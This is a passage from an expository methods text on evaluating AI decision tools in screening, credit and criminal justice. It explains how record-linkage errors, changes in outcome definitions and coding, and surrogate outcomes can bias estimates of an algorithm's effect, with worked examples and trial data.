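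False matches push the figure the other way. One per 10,000 women adds about 5 cancers that never happened, and without any missed matches the sensitivity would appear to be 250/355, or 70.4%. An error rate of 0.01% sounds negligible, but interval cancers are so rare that 5 false ones would make up about one in twenty of those recorded. In general,

apparent sensitivity = S / (S + (1 − *q*) · I + *f* · N)

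where S and I are the true numbers of screen-detected and interval cancers, *q* is the share of interval cancers that the linkage misses, and *f* is the number of false matches per woman among N women. With both errors at once, the example gives 250/345, or 72.5%.

Doidge and Harron (2019) note in *Reflections on modern methods* that the two errors can cancel out. With one false match per 5,000 women, 10 false cancers would replace the 10 missing ones, and the sensitivity would be exactly right, but the list of cases would still be wrong. A panel reviewing the interval cancers would examine the images of 10 healthy women, probably find nothing, and classify the cases as invisible tumours. It would never see the images of the 10 women whose cancers the linkage had missed, though some of those cancers might have been obvious.

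A woman who does have cancer can also be linked to another woman's tumour. She still counts as a case, but with the wrong date of diagnosis, which may place her cancer outside the follow-up window.

Missed matches in court records make releases look successful. The Ministry of Justice's *Splink Master Record* lists aliases among the faults in the ministry's data on courts, prisons and probation. If a released defendant gives a false name when he is arrested again, and nobody links the two records, the judge appears to have been right to release him.

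### Errors that differ between groups

Missed matches do little harm to a comparison if they are equally common in both groups. If two trial groups each have 100 interval cancers and the linkage misses 10% in both, the evaluator counts 90 in each. But if it misses 5% in the standard group and 15% in the AI group, the counts are 95 and 85, and AI appears to have prevented 11% of interval cancers, which is close to the 12% difference in MASAI.

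Random assignment largely protects MASAI from this problem, and the researchers followed both groups over the same period. A before-and-after comparison lacks this protection. If the registry is still incomplete for the latest year, the evaluator undercounts the cancers missed under the new procedure. But linkage can also improve over time, and an algorithm introduced during the improvement would then seem to miss more cases than its predecessor. According to *Biases arising from linked administrative data for epidemiological research*, the share of birth records that researchers could link to a large Brazilian cohort rose from 39.4% to 80.2% between 2001 and 2015.

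False matches distort a comparison even when they are equally common in both groups. Suppose the AI group has 125 interval cancers and the standard group has 100, an increase of 25%. With 30 false matches added to each group, the counts become 155 and 130, and the increase appears to be only 19%. Shrinking the difference makes a real benefit harder to demonstrate in an ordinary trial, but it makes a non-inferiority trial easier to pass, because that kind of trial succeeds when the groups look alike. In this example, the 19% increase is just below the margin that MASAI used.

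Linkage also fails more often for some people than for others. In the Brazilian data, people whose records linked were better educated and more likely to live in cities and to be White. Such differences can mislead an evaluator checking whether an algorithm overlooks more cancers in one ethnic group. If the linkage misses 5% of interval cancers in one group and 20% in another, an algorithm that is equally accurate in both will seem more accurate in the second.

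In the complete data from the English birth records, Black mothers were about as likely as white mothers to have a recorded complication of delivery (odds ratio 0.98). When Harron and colleagues kept only the babies linked by the exact rule, the odds ratio fell to 0.80 (95% confidence interval 0.66 to 0.96), normally considered a significant difference, because the rule had left out a disproportionate number of Black mothers with complications. With the low-threshold weights, the odds ratio was 0.97.

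### How often the errors matter

*The Impact of Data Linkage Errors on Health and Social Research* (Monchka, Gedara and colleagues, 2026) found 13 studies that had measured the effect of linkage errors on results, and 11 of them reported a considerable impact. Five of the 11 concerned hazard ratios, two odds ratios and four rates or ratios. False matches made effects look smaller, while missed matches made estimates less precise and excluded some groups more than others. The 13 studies are probably not typical of linked research, since people tend to investigate linkage errors where they already suspect them. The review's abstract does not give how large the impacts were.

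Harron and colleagues describe three ways an evaluator can check a linkage. The first is to run it on a sample whose true matches are known, as they did with the babies. Such samples are rare, and theirs came from hospitals whose records were probably somewhat better than average. The second is to compare people whose records linked with those whose records did not, and look for missing groups. The third is to repeat the analysis with stricter and looser thresholds and see whether the conclusion changes.

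Evaluators can check the linkage of birth records by comparing linked and unlinked people, because every baby has a mother and so should link. This check fails for a cancer registry, because most screened women should not link, and those who do differ from the rest by having cancer. An evaluator can look for impossible matches instead. If a woman had a mammogram in March 2023, for example, any match between her and a 2022 death record is false. Missed matches are harder to find this way, but the evaluator can compare the number of interval cancers with the number expected from national figures, as the researchers did when they topped up the English mammography data.

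If some pairs remain doubtful, the evaluator can leave them out, counting a woman as having cancer only if the match is very strong and as healthy only if no registry record comes close. This helps test whether software gives higher scores to women with cancer, but it cannot show how many cancers a programme missed.

### Agreement between English health records

Comparing several sources for the same patients gives an idea of how much a single source misses. In *Concordance of Lung Cancer, Melanoma, and Renal Cell Cancer Diagnosis Information*, Kruithof, Souverein and colleagues (2026) took 89,797 patients from England's national cancer registry and looked for the same diagnoses in other records. About 98% also appeared in family doctors' records, but only 72% to 87%, depending on the cancer, appeared in hospital admissions. Older patients were more often missing from the hospital data, which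 included 71% of kidney cancer patients aged 80 or over, compared with 90% of those in their fifties.

Between 4% and 6% of the cancers in family doctors' records were not in the registry. Some of these may be missed matches, and others may be doctors' mistaken entries or cancers treated in private hospitals. The comparison cannot separate these causes, but all except the mistaken entries would lead an evaluator to leave out a real cancer.

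Strongman, Williams and Bhaskaran (2020), in *What are the implications of using individual and combined sources*, compared four English sources for the 20 most common types of cancer. The cancer registry alone contained at least 92% of breast, lung, bowel and prostate cancers, but only 65% of bladder cancers. Their benchmark combined the same four sources and accepted any registry entry that nothing contradicted, so it probably favoured the registry.

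Hospital admissions also gave later dates for cancers than the benchmark did. For breast cancer the median delay was 27 days, and for one patient in twenty it was a year or more. A tumour found 14 months after a mammogram but dated to month 26 in hospital records falls outside a two-year window, so the woman is counted as healthy.

### Permission to link

Linking records requires names, which are sensitive when combined with diagnoses. Many countries therefore have a trusted third party do the matching. The screening programme sends this organisation names and study numbers without results, and the registry sends names and case numbers without diagnoses. The third party returns a list of which study numbers match which case numbers, and the researchers use it to join the algorithm's scores to the cancer diagnoses without seeing any names.

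This separation protects patients but hides doubtful matches from the people analysing the data. A researcher who receives the list cannot see that a surname differed or that a date of birth was missing. The third party can pass on the match weights, which reveal nothing about the patient, so that the researcher can test other thresholds. *Use of population-based cancer registry data to evaluate organized breast cancer screening*, a 2026 review of European studies, found four that did not even say how they had linked their records.

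Some laws require consent to data transfer, and refusals leave further gaps in the records. In Tyrol, a woman who refuses to have her screening data transferred appears in the central database as an empty record marked "data transfer declined", according to *Introduction of organised mammography screening in tyrol*. Evaluators cannot follow her, so they should treat her as censored, not as healthy. Refusals may be rare. *Interval cancers in the Dutch breast cancer screening programme*, from 1999, reports that 0.07% of women withheld authorisation, equivalent to 35 women in a programme of 50,000. A gap of that size would matter only if those women were unusually likely to have cancer.

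Researchers usually need several approvals to link records without people's consent. *Challenges in administrative data linkage for research* (Harron, Dibben and colleagues, 2017) describes a UK study linking identifiable records, for which researchers applied to the organisation holding the data, the trusted third party, an ethics committee and a group that advises on using confidential patient information. The panels had different remits but often reviewed the same material. In Australia, a study of the whole population needed approvals in every state and territory.

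Germany has 11 cancer registries and strict data protection rules, so *German mammography screening program* estimated programme sensitivity from health insurance claims instead of registry linkage. *Evaluation of lung cancer early detection* describes a scheme for former asbestos workers in which researchers can link records under pseudonyms without consent, but only with certain registries. A federal office must authorise any use of data that are not anonymous. Such rules may be one reason why PRAIM still has no interval cancer results.

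### Delays and costs

Around 2019, adding the cancer registry to England's main research database of family doctors' records cost a project about £10,000 and typically delayed it by three to six months. In each year from 2014 to 2017, only between a fifth and just over a third of published cancer studies based on that database used the registry.

Registries also need time to complete their records. In the Dutch programme, researchers could not link the records of women screened in 1993 until 1996 at the earliest, because a two-year screening interval had to pass and the registry then had to complete its records. For technical reasons they linked region by region, which missed some women diagnosed outside their home region, an estimated 4% or so of interval cancers nationally. In the UK, the Ministry of Justice used to link court, prison and probation records by fixed rules, and analysts could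 wait up to a year for the result. Since adopting Splink, it has updated the linked data every week.

Evaluators in the Nordic countries rarely have to work out whether two records belong to the same person, because each resident has one personal number that hospitals, courts, tax offices, schools and the military all use. Harron and colleagues describe linkage with these numbers as accurate enough for researchers to pool patients from several countries when studying rare diseases. Evaluators still need legal permission to link the records.

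The United States has no comparable number, and its states run their own cancer registries. Federal privacy rules let researchers use health records without the patient's permission once someone has removed the identifying details, but linkage needs those details. To join a registry to social data from the National Center for Health Statistics, researchers need approval from the centre's ethics board and a review board at the state health department, as Lima, Hasan and colleagues (2025) report in *Optimizing data linkage for maximizing the potential of Luxembourg’s national cancer registry*. A woman who has a mammogram in New Jersey and a biopsy in Florida may be missing from the only registry the evaluator has permission to use.

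The European Union plans to replace national procedures with a common one. Its regulation on the European Health Data Space entered into force in March 2025, but most of the rules on reusing health records for research will apply only from March 2029. Until then, evaluators in Europe depend on national rules. Under the new rules, each member state will have a body that issues permits, normally within three months of a complete application. Registries will have to supply data, and patients will be able to opt out.

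### Who may link

The three records needed to judge a reviewer often belong to different organisations. A software vendor may hold the scores, the hospital holds the radiologists' decisions, and the registry holds the diagnoses. The vendor has no patients of its own and usually no right to patients' names or diagnoses, so it depends on a hospital or university to apply for the data. The European regulation accepts testing algorithms as a purpose for using data, and companies will be able to request permits themselves. The registry also depends on the others, because it can test a score only if someone stored it.

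In criminal justice, outcomes are easier to track when an organisation holds the records itself. A court has its own record of whether a defendant returned for a hearing. The UK Ministry of Justice can link data from courts, prisons and probation without a data-sharing agreement because it owns all of it, but the police hold the arrest records. In a pilot in Essex, the ministry uses Splink to find the police reference numbers of people on probation, and sends the numbers to the police every day to learn of new arrests. The pilot is for supervision, but a similar link could show judges what happened to the people they released.

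An individual reviewer may still learn very little from an approved link. Researchers often have to analyse linked data in a secure setting, where staff check every table before release and, in many countries, block small counts, such as those below five. MASAI had five or six interval cancers per radiologist in each group, so almost every count in a table by radiologist and year would be too small to release.

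## Outcome definitions that change during follow-up

Even a correctly linked record can mislead an evaluator if the rules for recording outcomes changed after the index decision. Suppose an American hospital starts using an algorithm in 2015 to help doctors decide which patients with chest pain can go home. By 2016, recorded heart attacks among the patients sent home have more than doubled. The doctors may have trusted the algorithm too much, but a change in coding could also explain the increase. American hospitals switched to new diagnosis codes in October 2015, and one widely used way of grouping the codes began to count a common kind of heart attack it had previously left out.

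Outcome drift is a change over time in how people define, record or code an outcome, apart from any change in how often it happens. It has three main causes:

- With a new definition, experts, regulators or lawmakers decide that different events count.
- With new coding, the idea behind the outcome stays the same, but staff file it under different codes or in a different system.
- With new behaviour, the definition and the codes stay the same, but the people who record outcomes do so more often, less often or differently.

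| Change | Date | Main cause |
|---|---|---|
| New diagnosis codes in the US (ICD-9 to ICD-10) | October 2015 | Coding |
| New definition of sepsis | 2016 | Definition |
| In-situ tumours counted as interval cancers or not | Varies between studies | Definition |
| Pandemic payment holidays | 2020 | Behaviour |
| Common EU definition of default | By January 2021 | Definition |
| Incident-based crime reporting in the US | January 2021 | Coding |
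| Legal cannabis in a growing number of US states | From 2012 | Definition |

### New codes for the same illnesses

Ellis, Hsu and colleagues (2020), in *Diagnostic Category Prevalence in 3 Classification Systems*, used insurance claims from 2010 to 2017, covering about 22 million people in an average month, to measure the effect of the American switch. The number of available codes rose from 14,567 to 71,486. Researchers usually sort these codes into a few hundred categories with software. In two such groupings, the prevalence of about one category in six rose or fell by at least 20% at the switch. The figures below come from the grouping that the US government uses to adjust payments to health insurers.

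| Category | Patients per 10,000 people, September 2015 | Change at the switch |
|---|---|---|
| Heart attack | 0.9 | +131.5% |
| Diabetes with chronic complications | 27.5 | +92.4% |
| Diabetes without complications | 116.8 | −19.1% |
| Completed pregnancy with complications | 5.2 | −54.5% |

Heart attacks hardly changed in the second grouping, which had always included the type of heart attack that the first grouping added in 2015. For diabetes, the rise in the first category (about 25 per 10,000) nearly equals the fall in the second (about 22), which suggests that most of these patients moved from one to the other. Under the old codes, doctors recorded diabetes and low blood sugar separately. The new codes combine them, and the software files the combined code under complications.

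Doctors seldom used some of the new codes in 2015 and 2016 and began to use them regularly only in 2017. Partly for this reason, recorded diabetes with chronic complications rose by a further 24% over the 26 months after the switch. An evaluator who corrects only for the jump in October 2015 would treat all of this later rise as a real increase in the condition.

Follow-up windows can also make a sudden change look gradual. Suppose a hospital's patients have 20 recorded heart attacks per 1,000 people a year under the old grouping, and therefore about 46 under the new one. With a one-year window, the rate is 20 for patients who went home in October 2014 and 46 for those who went home from October 2015 onwards. Patients who went home in April 2015 have half their window under each grouping, so their rate is about 33. On a chart by month of index decision, the new codes make decisions appear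 to worsen steadily over a year.

### Sepsis and in-situ tumours

In 2016 an international group of experts redefined sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The original definition, Sepsis-1, required little more than an infection with signs of inflammation, such as fever and a fast pulse. The new definition, Sepsis-3, requires a rise in a score that measures organ failure.

Several studies have applied both an older definition and Sepsis-3 to the same patients. *Epidemiology of sepsis and septic shock in intensive care units* covers 22 Japanese intensive care units, *Accuracy of the Identification and Prognosis Prediction of SOFA-Based Sepsis-3* covers an emergency department, and *Comparative Analyses of the Impact of Different Criteria for Sepsis Diagnosis* covers people who developed infections after bleeding around the brain.

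| Patients with an infection | Older definition | Sepsis-3 | Met both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 618 in Japanese intensive care | 530 (Sepsis-2) | 569 | 501 |
| 481 in an emergency department | 288 (Sepsis-2) | 339 | 259 |
| 129 after a brain bleed | 125 (Sepsis-1) | 60 | – |

In two comparisons, the number of patients counted as having sepsis was 7% and 18% higher under Sepsis-3 than under Sepsis-2, but it was half the number under Sepsis-1, so the effect on a hospital's figures depends on which definition it used before. In Japan, 21.7% of patients who met Sepsis-2 died in hospital, compared with 19.8% of those who met Sepsis-3. A hospital that switched from Sepsis-2 to Sepsis-3 in the same month it adopted a sepsis algorithm could therefore have reported a lower death rate even if the algorithm prevented no deaths.

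Researchers can also apply the same definition differently. The researchers who studied brain bleeds scored the heart and circulation part of Sepsis-3 in two ways. With each method, they identified 60 patients with sepsis, but only 49 patients were in both groups. Researchers have not settled on one definition either. *Endpoint-specific mortality associated with malignancy among adults with sepsis or septic shock*, a meta-analysis from October 2026, pools 13 estimates based on Sepsis-1, 32 on Sepsis-2, 29 on Sepsis-3 and 12 on diagnosis codes.

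Breast screening studies differ on whether to count in-situ tumours as interval cancers. Some definitions include only invasive tumours, though the vast majority of interval cancers are invasive, according to the review *The epidemiology, radiology and biological characteristics of interval breast cancers*. The Spanish study *Tumor phenotype and breast density in distinct categories of interval cancer* excluded in-situ tumours, while *Interval cancers in the Dutch breast cancer screening programme* counted them.

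In the MASAI trial, leaving out the in-situ tumours (7 interval cancers with AI and 4 without) widens the gap between the groups.

| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | AI group | Standard group | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1.55 | 1.76 | 12% lower |
| Invasive only | 1.41 | 1.68 | 16% lower |

If a programme had counted all interval cancers before it adopted AI and only invasive ones afterwards, it would have reported a 20% reduction, from 1.76 to 1.41.

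### Defaults and payment holidays

Banks used to set many details of the definition of default themselves. According to *A procedure for loss-optimising default definitions across simulated credit risk scenarios* (2019), they often did so with a roll rate analysis, which tabulates how many borrowers at each stage of arrears get worse over a period such as 12 months. The aim is to find the point after which most borrowers never catch up. The European Banking Authority's common definition, which banks had to adopt by January 2021, replaced many of these choices. It specifies how large arrears must be before the count of days starts and how long a borrower must pay on time before the default ends.

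For the EBA's *Results from the data collection exercise on the proposed regulatory changes* (2016), banks applied a draft of these rules to samples of their existing loans. This changed the estimated one-year default rate, even though the borrowers and their payments were the same.

| Type of loan | Relative change in default rate |
|---|---|
| Consumer loans other than mortgages and cards | +40% |
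| Household mortgages | +23% |
| Credit cards and other revolving credit | −17% |

The EBA calls the estimates indicative only, and the card figure rests on between 5 and 11 banks. The draft also set the threshold for arrears on consumer debts at €200, twice the €100 that now applies. Still, if a lender had introduced a consumer-loan algorithm in January 2021 and its default rate had then risen from 2.0% to 2.8%, the new definition could explain the whole increase. At the Norwegian bank SpareBank 1 SMN, loans classed as defaulted grew by 1,193 million kroner in the first nine months of 2021, mainly because of the new definition. The EBA (2026) changed the definition again in May 2026, when it extended a limit on overdue invoices from 30 to 90 days for factoring companies, which buy firms' unpaid invoices.

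Payment holidays changed which loans counted as defaults, even though the definition of default stayed the same. Suppose a lender grants a loan on 1 December 2019 and counts defaults for a year. The borrower loses his job in March, and without help he would miss the April instalment and default at the start of July. Instead, the lender lets him pause payments until the end of September. He misses the October instalment and defaults on 31 December, a month after the lender stopped counting, so the loan officer's approval counts as correct.

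Banks knew that payment holidays kept them from seeing which customers were in trouble. The Polish bank mBank found it hard to tell whether customers on payment holidays would have paid on time. In 2020 it moved 3.2 billion zlotys of loans into a higher risk class based on customers' behaviour, although it had no evidence that their risk had risen significantly. The European Central Bank told banks to assess borrowers on payment holidays too, and not to rely only on days past due to spot rising risk (ECB, 2020). That makes sense for managing risk, but it replaces a computer's count of days past due with the judgement of bank staff, which can vary between banks.

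### Crime counts and cannabis

Before 2021, American police forces could send the FBI monthly crime totals, but for its 2021 figures the FBI accepted only a separate report on each incident. The old system generally counted only the most serious offence in an incident, while the new one records up to ten, so a burglary that ended in an assault can now add two offences to the figures.

Many police forces were not ready for the switch. The old system typically covered 98% of the population, according to the Council on Criminal Justice's *Completeness*, but the new one covered 65.7% in 2021, according to BJS's *NIBRS Estimation Project*. New York City and Los Angeles were missing, and CNN (2022) reported that only 2% of California's more than 700 agencies had sent any data. The FBI declined to compare 2021 with earlier years (Congressional Research Service, *NIBRS Participation Rates and Federal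 Crime Data Quality*).

Coverage had also grown unevenly. According to BJS, the new system covered 16% of Texans in 2016 and 98% in 2021. Adding up the raw incident reports for Texas would have shown roughly six times as much crime in 2021 as in 2016, even if crime had not changed.

Studies that follow named defendants avoid this problem because they rely on court files rather than the national figures, which contain no names. The problem matters when evaluators need a benchmark. If a Californian county had adopted a risk score in 2021 and then seen more new arrests among the people its judges released, evaluators could not have used the FBI's figures to check whether crime had also risen in neighbouring counties.

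Legalising cannabis changes reoffending rates directly. Suppose judges release 1,000 people in the year before a state legalises possession, and the police arrest 300 of them within a year, 40 of them only for possessing cannabis. If the next 1,000 people behave the same way after the law changes, the police arrest 260. The rearrest rate falls from 30% to 26%, and a risk score the court adopted that year would seem to have prevented 40 rearrests. The police may also stop making such arrests before the law takes effect, or search fewer cars because the smell of cannabis no longer gives them grounds to. Either would be a change in police behaviour, which researchers could not date from the statute.

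### Coding a sample both ways

If staff classify the same cases under the old and the new rule, the evaluator can calculate a comparability ratio:

C = cases under the new rule / cases under the old rule

*Pediatric complex chronic conditions classification system version 2* compares old and new codes for 56,099 deaths from 1996 that had both. The old codes put 2,466 of them in the category for diseases of the nerves and muscles, and the new codes put 2,337 there, so C, the ratio of the new count to the old, is 0.948. Suppose a hospital recorded 200 such deaths in its last year with the old codes and 190 in its first year with the new codes and an algorithm. The new codes would have produced this apparent 5% improvement without the algorithm, because 200 × 0.948 is about 190.

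The ratio is itself an estimate. If *a* cases meet both rules, *b* only the old one and *c* only the new one, the standard error of its logarithm is

√((*b* + *c*) / ((*a* + *b*)(*a* + *c*)))

In the Japanese sepsis study, *a* is 501, *b* is 29 and *c* is 68. The ratio is 569/530, or 1.07, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.04 to 1.11.

A comparability ratio can correct totals but not judgments about individual cases. Even with a ratio of 1.07, 97 of the Japanese patients met only one of the two definitions. If an algorithm had raised an alert for one of the 68 who met only Sepsis-3, and the doctor had dismissed it, she would have rejected a false alarm under the old definition but introduced an error under the new one.

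### Recomputing old outcomes

An evaluator who has the raw records can apply the new definition to old cases. In its *Guidelines on default definition* (2016), the EBA asked banks to do this with their historical loans where possible. Deloitte's *FSI News* (2016) also lists comparing the results under both definitions and adding a safety margin to risk estimates while the data still mix the two.

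Banks can do this only if they know which definition applied when. For *New definition of default*, Prorokowski (2022) interviewed staff at 10 European banks around the time of the switch. Three banks had no complete record of their past definitions, and two others could not find out when past definitions took effect. Only 10 of the 72 banks he approached agreed to take part, so the problem may be more or less common elsewhere.

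Which old cases the evaluator recomputes also matters. Researchers in Greifswald, whose abstract appears in *ESICM LIVES 2016* (2016), applied Sepsis-3 only to patients they had earlier classed as having severe sepsis or septic shock. This can remove patients from the list but cannot add any. In the Japanese data, the same procedure would have missed 68 of the 569 patients with Sepsis-3.

Recomputing arrest outcomes can be simple. If the files list every charge, the evaluator can leave out arrests made only for cannabis possession, both before and after the law changed.

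### Freezing the definition

Researchers can also fix the definition in the study protocol, with the exact list of codes and the version of the grouping software, and use it until the last follow-up window closes. This stops them from choosing a more flattering definition after seeing the results. A fixed definition works well for an outcome such as "90 days past due on any amount over €100", which a bank can calculate from payment dates even if the regulator later changes its definition.

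A fixed outcome definition fails when the codes it lists go out of use. American doctors and hospitals used the new ICD-10-CM codes for 99.8% of diagnoses in October 2015, and only 5% of the old ICD-9-CM codes have an exact equivalent among them. A protocol that listed old codes had to be translated, which brought the problems that Ellis and colleagues found.

### Comparing cases from the same period

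The simplest protection is to compare decisions made in the same months, so that any change in definition falls at the same point in their follow-up. Suppose the true rates of heart attack are 20 per 1,000 with an algorithm and 25 without. If new codes raise both recorded rates by 131.5%, to about 46 and 58, the algorithm still seems to prevent a fifth of heart attacks. If the new rule instead adds 20 mild cases per 1,000 to each group, the rates are 40 and 45. The difference is still 5 per 1,000, but the relative reduction shrinks to 11%. Whether a comparison group preserves the ratio or the difference therefore depends on the kind of change.

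The two groups must also be subject to the same coding rules. Canadian provinces adopted the new ICD-10 diagnosis codes at different times. *Implementation of ICD-10 in Canada* (Walker, Hennessy and colleagues, 2012) covers provinces that switched between 1998 and 2005. During those years, hospitals in different provinces could have coded identical patients under different systems on the same day.

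Comparing cases from the same period does not help if the AI tool itself changes what people record. Much hospital software already influences what doctors record by offering them a list of diagnoses as they type, according to *Impact of ICD-10-CM Transition on Mental Health Diagnoses Recording*. In Alberta, software translates doctors' own terms into diagnosis codes. Sandhu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Comparing terminology mappings to ICD-10 coded data in Discharge Abstract Database*, compared the software's codes with the official discharge codes in 498,834 hospital records and found that even the first three characters matched only 43.4% of the time. This is not evidence about AI tools, but it shows how much a diagnosis code can depend on how it was produced.

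A sepsis alert could have a stronger effect on recorded outcomes, because it prompts doctors to look for sepsis and write it down. Suppose two groups of 1,000 patients would each have 100 cases of sepsis without the alert. In the group without it, doctors record 70 cases. In the other group, the alert leads to earlier treatment, which prevents 10 cases, and doctors record 81 of the remaining 90. Recorded sepsis is 16% higher with the alert, although actual sepsis is 10% lower.

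A comparability ratio can correct this if the evaluator calculates one for each group. Staff who don't know which patients had the tool review a sample of notes from both groups and decide who had sepsis. If they find every case, the ratios of true to recorded cases are 100/70 and 90/81, and the corrected totals are 100 and 90. But an alert may also prompt doctors to order more blood tests, and the organ failure score depends on those tests. The notes from the two groups would then differ too, and the evaluator would have to use an outcome whose recording the tool cannot affect, such as death.

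## Early outcomes used in place of late ones

Death is hard to miscode, but it is usually the last outcome available. Several trials of screening for ovarian, bowel and lung cancer took at least 15 years to publish results on deaths, according to *The National Health Service–Galleri multicancer screening trial*, which describes the design of a trial of a blood test for many cancers. Few hospitals will wait that long to judge software, so they use a surrogate outcome, such as the number of cancers found at screening. Lenders similarly count missed first instalments before any loan can default.

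### When an early measurement can stand in

The statistician Ross Prentice published the best-known test of a surrogate in 1989. *Carotid intimal-media thickness as a surrogate for cardiovascular disease events* lists its four criteria. Here Z is the procedure (for example, with or without an algorithm), S is the surrogate and T is the late outcome.

1. The procedure affects the late outcome: P(T | Z) ≠ P(T).
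2. The procedure affects the surrogate: P(S | Z) ≠ P(S).
3. The late outcome depends on the surrogate: P(T | S) ≠ P(T).
4. Once the surrogate is known, the procedure tells nothing more about the late outcome: P(T | S, Z) = P(T | S).

The fourth criterion is the hardest to meet. If tumour size is the surrogate for death from breast cancer, two women with 12-millimetre tumours must have the same chance of dying, whether a radiologist found the tumour alone or with software. If the extra tumours found with software are mostly slow-growing, women whose tumours were found that way will have a lower chance of dying at every tumour size, and the criterion fails.

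An evaluator can check whether a surrogate is valid only with late outcomes from both procedures, so the check takes as long as waiting for those outcomes and using them directly. A surrogate that passes for one procedure can also fail for the next. Passing does not prove that the surrogate affects the outcome, because the two may share a cause, as *Bayesian meta‐analytical methods to incorporate multiple surrogate endpoints in drug development process* points out. For example, people with steady jobs may keep more probation appointments and commit fewer crimes. If employment explains both, text reminders would improve attendance without reducing crime.

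A treatment can improve the surrogate while worsening the outcome. *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (2016) gives the example of drugs for irregular heartbeats. Extra heartbeats after a heart attack signal a higher risk of death, so doctors expected drugs that suppressed them to save lives. A trial of more than 1,700 patients in the late 1980s found that the drugs increased deaths.

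*Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026) gives three conditions that together rule out this surrogate paradox. Better surrogate values must go with better outcomes, the treatment must not make the surrogate worse at any level, and treated people must do at least as well as untreated people with the same surrogate value. The heart drugs presumably failed the third condition, which nobody can check from early data.

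### The surrogate index

Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine several early measurements into one forecast. (The name has nothing to do with the index decision.) The evaluator needs older records that contain both the early measurements and the late outcome, and a new experiment that has only the early measurements so far. From the older records she estimates the average late outcome of people with early measurements *s* and background characteristics *x*:

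μ(*s*, *x*) = E[T | S = *s*, X = *x*]

She then gives everyone in the experiment their predicted value and compares the groups:

estimated effect = average μ with the algorithm − average μ without it

Suppose a probation service randomly selects half of 2,000 people, and officers see an algorithm's recommended level of supervision for that half only. The service wants to know how this affects convictions within two years, but only three months have passed.

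| First three months | Convicted within two years (past cases) | Without algorithm | With algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| No arrest, no missed appointment | 25% | 600 | 660 |
| Missed appointment only | 45% | 240 | 220 |
| Arrest | 80% | 160 | 120 |

Without the algorithm, the forecast is 600 × 0.25 + 240 × 0.45 + 160 × 0.80 = 386 convictions, or 38.6%. With it, the forecast is 360, or 36.0%. The service can report an expected fall of 2.6 percentage points 21 months before the follow-up window closes.

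The forecast depends on three assumptions. The groups must be comparable at the start, which random assignment takes care of. The algorithm must affect convictions only through the early measurements, which is Prentice's fourth criterion. The relation between early measurements and convictions must still hold in the new experiment, which Athey and colleagues call comparability.

Suppose the algorithm recommends close supervision for only three months, and some people wait until it ends to reoffend. If 30% of the group with a clean start are convicted instead of 25%, the total number convicted with the algorithm is 393, or 39.3%. The algorithm has done harm, although the index predicted an improvement. The evaluator could not have discovered this in advance, because the older records come from before the algorithm was used and the experiment has no conviction data yet.

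Athey and colleagues tested the method on a job-training programme in California, where researchers had followed participants for nine years. They treated Riverside County as the new experiment and estimated the relation between early and late employment from three other sites. The programme raised employment in Riverside by an average of 6.4 percentage points over the nine years. The index predicted 6.1 points from the first six quarters of data, but only 1.1 points from the first quarter alone. The measured effect over the first six quarters was 11.7 points, nearly twice the nine-year average, because the early gain faded.

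Even here, comparability did not quite hold, because people in Riverside worked about one percentage point less than people elsewhere with the same early records, a difference too large to put down to chance. Without the assumption that the programme affected later work only through the early outcomes, the same six quarters of data were consistent with any long-run effect from −18.6 to +12.4 percentage points. The good forecast therefore depended on that assumption, which nobody could have confirmed at the time.

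### Why AI tools strain the old relation

A new AI tool may change the relationship between early and late outcomes more than a move from one county to another does. In older screening data, radiologists found every screen-detected cancer unaided, but software can add tumours of a different kind. Most of the extra invasive cancers found in MASAI were of the lowest grade, so a forecast that assumed each one brought the benefit of an average screen-detected cancer would overstate the benefit.

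The problem is worse if developers train the tool on the surrogate itself. Suppose a lender's model learns to refuse applicants who are likely to miss their first instalment. The remaining borrowers will nearly all start well, including those who will run out of money in the second year, so a clean start predicts later repayment less well than it did for earlier borrowers. Athey and colleagues give a similar example from advertising. Clicks predict purchases when the advertisements are informative, but clickbait raises clicks without making anyone want the product. They suggest adding a second measurement, such as time spent on the seller's website, which would reduce the error but might not remove it.

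### Cancers found, tumour stage and deaths

The cancer detection rate is the usual early measure of AI in mammography. Sandler Rahat and colleagues noted in November 2025 that there was no direct evidence that AI reading improves survival from breast cancer. Older trials, which mostly compared screening with ordinary care, show that detection can be a weak guide to later outcomes.

*Late-Stage Outcomes as Surrogates for Mortality in Cancer Screening Trials* (Rebolj, Brentnall and colleagues, 2025) covers 57 randomised trials, 13 of them on breast cancer. For each trial, it gives the effect of screening on the number of late-stage cancers and on the share of cancers that were late-stage, both as ratios. Dividing the first ratio by the second gives the effect on the total number of cancers. Four of the breast trials show how these measures can differ.

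| Trial | All breast cancers | Late-stage cancers | Breast cancer deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-County (Sweden) | +30% | −21% | −28% |
| Malmö (Sweden) | +24% | −17% | −4% |
| HIP (New York) | +5% | −16% | −22% |
| CNBSS-1 (Canada) | +22% | +55% | +36% |

In seven of the 13 trials, the screened group had at least 15% more cancers than the comparison group. Breast cancer deaths in those seven were on average about the same in both groups, while in the other six they were about 15% lower with screening. These are crude averages of noisy results, and some of the trials tested examination by hand, but they don't support the idea that finding more cancers means preventing more deaths.

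The share of cancers that are late-stage can also mislead, since it can fall just because a test finds more cancers. In CAP, a British trial of a blood test for prostate cancer, the share was 37% lower among men invited for testing because the test had found nearly 60% more cancers in total. The number of aggressive cancers per man was the same in both groups, and deaths differed by only 4%, which could be chance. The share of small tumours in Copenhagen may likewise have risen only because more cancers were found.

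The number of late-stage cancers per person screened is a better candidate. A 2024 meta-analysis in *JAMA* by Feng and colleagues compared it with deaths in 41 trials. The correlation between screening's effects on the two outcomes was 0.92 for lung cancer, 0.39 for bowel cancer and 0.70 for breast cancer. The breast cancer figure came from six trials, and its confidence interval ran from −0.26 to 0.96. Rebolj and colleagues, with more than twice as many breast cancer trials, found a correlation of 0.79 (0.49 to 0.94).

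IARC's *Cancer screening metrics* (2024), the World Health Organization cancer agency's guide to the *JAMA* study, stresses that breast cancer deaths fell much less than late-stage breast cancers. In the study's regression, a further 10% reduction in late-stage cancers was associated with only about a 3% reduction in deaths.

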